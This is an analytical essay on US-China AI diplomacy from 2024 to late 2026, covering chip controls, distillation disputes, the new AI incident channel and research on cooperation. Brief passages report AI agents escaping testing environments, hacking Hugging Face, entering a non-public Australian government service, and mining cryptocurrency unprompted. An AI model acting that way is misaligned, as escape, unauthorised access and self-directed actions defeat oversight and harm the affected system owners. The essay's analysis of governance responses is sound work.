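American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and had not held a second round by early September 2026. The Americans focused on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticized US restrictions on their AI industry. The talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader discussion, according to the magazine article *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not engage seriously with the risks of the most advanced models. A few months after the talks, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

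Seth Center, the former State Department official who led the American team, later said that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not work for a subject as new and fluid as AI. Delegates may follow a script to avoid negotiating, or because they have no authority to depart from a position their superiors have agreed. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, so American officials had trouble working out whom to negotiate with.

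This differs somewhat from the American habit, which Lieberthal had criticized in 2012, of seeing a single Chinese strategy where there was none. On AI, the Americans knew that authority was divided but not who held it, which made it harder to tell whether the Chinese government was unwilling to cooperate or just disorganized. Wang Yiwei, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the Communist Party may be ready to create a "leading group" on AI, a type of body that centralizes decisions across agencies and is often chaired by Xi. Such a group would give Washington a clearer counterpart, but it might not be more flexible in negotiations.

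Chinese analysts have a different worry. According to Geopolitechs, many doubt that an agreement with the United States would last, because Congress or a later administration could undermine it. They fear that China might make real concessions and then find American politicians citing the same arrangements as proof that China was failing to comply. The doubt is well founded, since American policy does change with elections. Better knowledge of the American system might therefore strengthen it, which fits Wang Jisi's remark in 2025 that understanding does not necessarily bring trust.

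Track II dialogues can correct genuine misunderstandings. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The development, application and governance of AI in China and the United States"; Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution have held fourteen on AI and international security since October 2019. Each institution also published three reports explaining AI terms, much like the common vocabulary the monograph recommended for cybersecurity. China wants more of these meetings, and participants say the meetings help prepare for official talks. American officials are skeptical and allege that China sends spies to the meetings. Like the Chinese fear about joint testing, this fear discourages the contact that could show whether it is justified.

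Distrust has affected scientists less than governments. Researchers in the two countries write more papers together, including papers on AI safety, than researchers in any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. But Xiao reports that direct contact has become harder. She argues that experts need places to meet without risking future travel or exchanges.

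### The power gap and the chip controls

Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins." American officials have long seen AI as a possible source of strategic advantage, and on that assumption every Chinese advance is an American loss. The two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also say that protecting the US lead matters for national security. Chinese officials more often present AI as a source of economic growth, so they see US chip controls as an attack on China's development.

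In 2012, Wang and Lieberthal wrote that Beijing saw technology controls as evidence of Washington's fundamental distrust. These controls matter more for AI because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the strongest models. By one estimate, China has a seventh of America's computing power. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it believes it is behind. The weaker side has reason to be cautious, since an agreement to limit a technology can preserve the leader's advantage. China has often asked the United States to ease its chip controls as a condition for discussing AI.

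Wang and Lieberthal expected a narrowing gap in power to increase distrust, but in AI it has also given both governments a reason to talk. In May 2026, Geopolitechs cited estimates that Chinese models were seven or eight months behind the best American ones. A Chinese government adviser thought Beijing might no longer need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April. Washington also had new reasons to talk. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it alarmed American officials. If Chinese developers were about to match it, American safeguards alone would not keep such tools from criminals and terrorists.

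The success of Chinese AI companies also led to new accusations. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, shocked Silicon Valley when it released Kimi K3, a model close in capability to the best American ones. Officials in Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied American capabilities, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions.

American chip policy has loosened at times as well as tightened. During the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by around ten Chinese companies. Fudan University interpreted this as a shift from blanket restriction toward selective approval. Whether the controls work is also disputed. UCS's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that US technology restrictions have failed to slow Chinese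 progress and may have hastened it by making China more self-reliant, though it concedes that nobody can know how Chinese industry would have developed without them. If the argument is right, the controls have reduced trust and done little for US security.

### The exchange of September 2026

Accusations and replies in September 2026 came close to the self-reinforcing cycle that Wang and Lieberthal described. Each side was already restricting the other's technology on security grounds. Washington had limited imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and was considering extra reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had banned its staff from using the model.

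On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The dispute concerned distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials saw "aggressive, malicious" efforts to take capabilities that American companies had developed. China's commerce ministry answered that distillation was standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese laboratories. China also accused the United States of suppressing its companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, so the quarrel was mainly about permission and scale. Like the 2012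 complaints about stolen trade secrets, it was also about how far the Chinese state was responsible for what Chinese companies did.

Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to Claude and captured the exchanges as training data. It said that people from China's armed forces and defense companies had in some cases entered weapons plans and sensitive surveillance data. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress by blocking sales of chip-making equipment and acting against distillation, chip smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centers. Anthropic wanted to protect the American lead, so a slowdown that let China catch up would have defeated one of its aims.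 To Beijing, the plan looked like a request to help manage a shared danger while accepting a weaker position.

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions for containing China. That description was partly accurate, because the proposal did include limits on China. The claim that the slowdown itself was a ploy is less convincing, because it would have restrained American companies too, and Trump rejected it to keep the American lead. Chinese state media and Trump each treated the proposal as favoring the other side.

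Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, had published an essay on AI risks on 13 September. The timing makes it unlikely that he was replying to Amodei, and his concerns were wider. He accused "hostile forces" of spreading political rumors with AI-generated content and warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised better tools for assessing risks and fixing vulnerabilities, and more international cooperation, especially with developing countries, but did not mention talks with the United States. His fear of political disruption from abroad closely resembles the fear for Communist Party rule that Wang put at the center of Chinese distrust. His concern about American cyber capabilities was also plausible, given what Mythos could do.

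Conflicting interests, as well as misreading, help explain these events. Washington had an interest in protecting American technology, and Beijing had an interest in obtaining chips, whatever either believed about the other's long-term goals. Distrust made it harder to separate the safety proposals from these disputes over technology.

### Obstacles other than distrust

Opposition to regulation in the United States would complicate an agreement even if Washington trusted Beijing. Trump has resisted calls for stronger rules on AI, which leaves the United States with few limits on its own companies to offer in exchange for Chinese ones. He presents this domestic position as a response to rivalry, arguing that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Some people who promote the idea of an AI race may have other motives. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI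 race*, the policy researcher Samm Sacks calls it an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China helps to get almost anything done. According to the article, some advocates are sincere, but others want government contracts, looser regulation and returns on their investments. American opposition to rules has limits, however. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, and California has its own law on advanced models.

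Commercial competition also gives companies a reason to resist limits. Chinese developers are seeking users worldwide with cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt, and some American companies have adopted them. Most leading American developers keep the workings of their models secret, though Bessent has said the United States needs more open models to compete. A shared rule on releasing powerful models would therefore affect the two industries differently, even if both governments thought it wise. Amodei wants to restrict access to chips for Chinese laboratories that compete with his own company, Anthropic, so those laboratories could oppose his plan for commercial reasons, whether or not they had a view of American grand strategy.

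The two governments also prefer different forums. China has emphasized the United Nations and the participation of developing countries, and some Chinese analysts think an arrangement between only the United States and China would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Cai's three conditions for cooperation were openness to those countries, reciprocity and a narrow agenda.

The term "AI safety" covers different things in the two countries. In the Track II meetings that Geopolitechs described, Chinese participants mostly discussed existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and the registration of models with regulators. American participants talked about catastrophic risks, including models that learn to deceive people or escape human control. They argued that governments had to prepare before a disaster, and that an accident in one country would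 soon affect the other. This difference in agendas probably contributed to the failure in Geneva, since it could disappoint both delegations even if neither suspected the other of bad faith.

The difference has narrowed since then. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese government's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. In September 2026 a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment. China has had incidents of its own, including a coding agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

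## What the two governments have agreed on AI without trust

The United States and China have reached several limited agreements on AI since 2024, while accusing each other of theft and obstruction. They have endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. No agreement so far limits the models either country can build.

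### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the earliest commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement in almost identical words. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge, and American officials had publicly urged China to join them earlier that year. The official talks in Geneva that May had produced no comparable commitment.

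Both sides gave up little by making the promise, since neither had said it wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. The promise did not cover uses of AI that can influence a nuclear decision long before anyone gives an order, such as sorting satellite images or warning of an incoming attack. The two leaders also created no way to check compliance. But they showed that their governments could settle on a common text about AI at a time when they agreed on little else.

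### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent called it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He presented the idea as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

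The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. This kept the most bitter dispute separate from the proposal, but it also meant China would get no relief on chips in return for agreeing. The Chinese side was guarded. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects without mentioning the American proposal.

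China had accepted it five days later, when the two governments ended Xi's state visit to Washington by announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China had often demanded easier access to chips before it would discuss AI, so its agreement suggests it had dropped that condition, as a Chinese government adviser predicted in May. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

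*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely but not completely. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but China's text did not use it. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

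### Shenzhen and the missing November round

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that Washington expected the dialogue to lead the two countries to share their best methods for checking advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, and to set up the direct channel for incidents (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). China had not published a comparable list of expectations. Bessent added that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

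Three days before that meeting, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power, a practice that Anthropic's chief executive had asked Washington to stop. The summit still went ahead on 19 November and was outwardly very friendly. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The meeting did not end the chip limits. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported that Washington had put several Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba.

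The main result on AI is known only from the American side. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. A rule for major operations would still allow a drone to select a target by itself in a small engagement. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who weighs the evidence or one who approves a list of targets in seconds.

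Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, does not mention a military understanding. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer, and Xi had used similar language in Washington in September. By contrast, both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024. Until China confirms the Shenzhen understanding or the two sides release a text, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American report of a conversation.

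There is no public sign that the November round of the dialogue took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a separate session. In an opinion article for Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but neither government appears to have published any results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

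### How an incident channel would work

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's CISS, told Lim and Kok that the system would need designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents, and emergency communication procedures. He thought these would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is the main danger.

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Suppose a similar swarm broke into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. If the channel worked, an American official responsible for such cases would contact a known counterpart in Beijing and explain which system had escaped and what the developer was doing to stop it. The official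 would also name an agreed category, such as an uncontained loss of control, so that the Chinese side knew at once how urgent the message was. The emergency procedures would set how soon the two officials had to speak again and what technical data they could share to help Chinese engineers block the agents.

The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The article also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a clearer trigger during the Cold War. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental,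 unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

AI incidents are harder to define because they range from embarrassing to catastrophic. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. A threshold low enough to include this case might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them carefully, but alerts sent only after serious damage would miss the early stage, when a warning is most useful.

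Chinese officials seem to know that these details are missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very tight in September and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November. The article listed the questions to settle: which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that fails to report. It added that without reports the two countries could not build a record of cases and learn from it how the risks were changing. It also called for including more countries in the discussion, which Washington has not listed among its aims.

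### Unanswered calls and absent companies

Direct lines between the two governments have a discouraging history. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary, so better equipment would not have helped. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could easily set up a notification system, but that the question was whether they would use it effectively.

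AI companies have no announced role in the channel, although they will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong. A government can pass on a warning quickly only if its own developers report to it quickly. California's law on advanced models, as passed in 2025, gave developers fifteen days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too slow for a crisis between two governments. In September, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure worldwide could share threats. Stanciuc noted an earlier report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the American side also intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, but the published agreement doesn't mention this.

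Even a perfect channel would be used only after a failure. Abiri therefore argues that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and that an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle to this. Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing comes close to this subject, but it would not require any company to adopt them.

### Shared vulnerability instead of trust

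Sun's main argument is that a notification system requires the two countries to recognize that both are vulnerable, not to "first establish strategic mutual trust". An escaped model could damage both Chinese and American networks, and each government would want to know quickly whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Sun thought the system could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises.

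The argument is strong for warnings. A government that doubts the other's long-term plans can still gain by sending a warning that prevents mistaken retaliation, and it gives up little if the other government never warns it in return. In trust-game terms, a warning channel reduces the loss from cooperating with a partner that defects.

Receiving a warning is harder, because someone in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe an American official who said that an intrusion was an accident. A government that had launched a real attack would have reason to say the same. The recipient needs some reason to believe this particular message, even if it does not trust American intentions over the next twenty years. Technical details that helped it stop the intrusion could provide that reason, because an attacker would not want to ruin its own operation. Such details might also expose a company's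 secrets or a weakness in its software, so deciding in advance what to share matters as much as setting up the line.

### Research on where rivals can cooperate

Two academic studies from 2025 help identify subjects that the governments could add. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues reviewed why rival states had worked together on strategic technologies, using American and Chinese cooperation in AI as a case study. They then examined whether joint work in different areas of safety research might advance harmful capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to hurt the other.

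They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or its development, such as whether a data center is training a very large model, ideally without seeing the model itself. Protocols are agreed procedures, for example for testing a model or responding to an accident. Chinese officials would probably refuse deep inspection, but scientists can design and test a verification method together without either country opening its own laboratories, and a method that reveals little might make inspection easier to accept later. Joint testing for dangerous abilities is more delicate, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself contain sensitive knowledge. They relied on expert reasoning about technical risks and did not measure the results of any joint project,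 so cooperation on a subject that looks safe by their criteria could still fail for political reasons.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI in their original languages, including government policies and companies' own rules. Using categories adapted from an existing archive of AI laws and policies, they looked for overlap in the risks named and the methods of governance proposed. They found strong or moderate agreement on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the need to involve many groups in governance.

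This is useful for choosing an agenda but weak evidence that an agreement would follow. Two governments can both want reliable AI and still refuse to show each other their test results. General wording also makes agreement look easier, since officials in Washington and Beijing may have different things in mind when they call for transparency.

### Glossaries and red lines

In the AI glossary from the Track II dialogue between Brookings and CISS, each institution explains the terms separately. This is sensible because a diplomat preparing for talks needs to know how the other side understands a term such as "human control", and a single compromise definition could hide the difference.

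The September announcements leave differences in terminology unresolved. In ordinary technical usage, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An American official who reports an "SI incident" and a Chinese official who expects reports of "AI incidents" probably have the same events in mind, but the published texts do not state this. The glossary has not settled the matter, and participants in an unofficial dialogue cannot bind either government.

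Other unofficial meetings have produced more specific agreements. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Officials could adapt a list like this into categories for the incident channel, so the two governments would start from something experts from both countries had already accepted.

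### Disagreement over what to attempt next

George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, an American consultancy, expects little until relations improve. After the New York talks he said that "substance will come only after mutual trust is built", and that the two governments could take up sensitive subjects such as distillation and AI weapons at later meetings. In November he told Ng that starting with something easy, such as farm trade, could help build that trust. But an AI accident could happen well before farm trade changed anyone's mind about the other country's intentions.

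Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested beginning with AI itself, through limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could slow even these. His proposal is close to Sun's view and to the findings of Bucknall and colleagues. Its main weakness is that the information that is safest to share may not be the information that would prevent a disaster. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together".

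Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace favor improving safety in parallel. Each country would strengthen its own safeguards for its own reasons and exchange information about them with the other. Neither would have to rely on the other's promises, and better safeguards on a Chinese model would protect Americans even if Beijing did not adopt them for that purpose. The approach works best for measures with few drawbacks for the country adopting them. If a safeguard delayed a new model by six months, a government would want to know that its rival was accepting a similar delay, which it could not confirm through an unverified exchange of information.

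Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, wants Washington to seek an agreement that constrains China's AI. This fits the American view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but China would need a strong reason to sign. The most valuable thing the United States could offer is access to advanced chips, but selling China more of them would weaken the constraint. Threatening tighter controls instead would support the Chinese suspicion that AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead.
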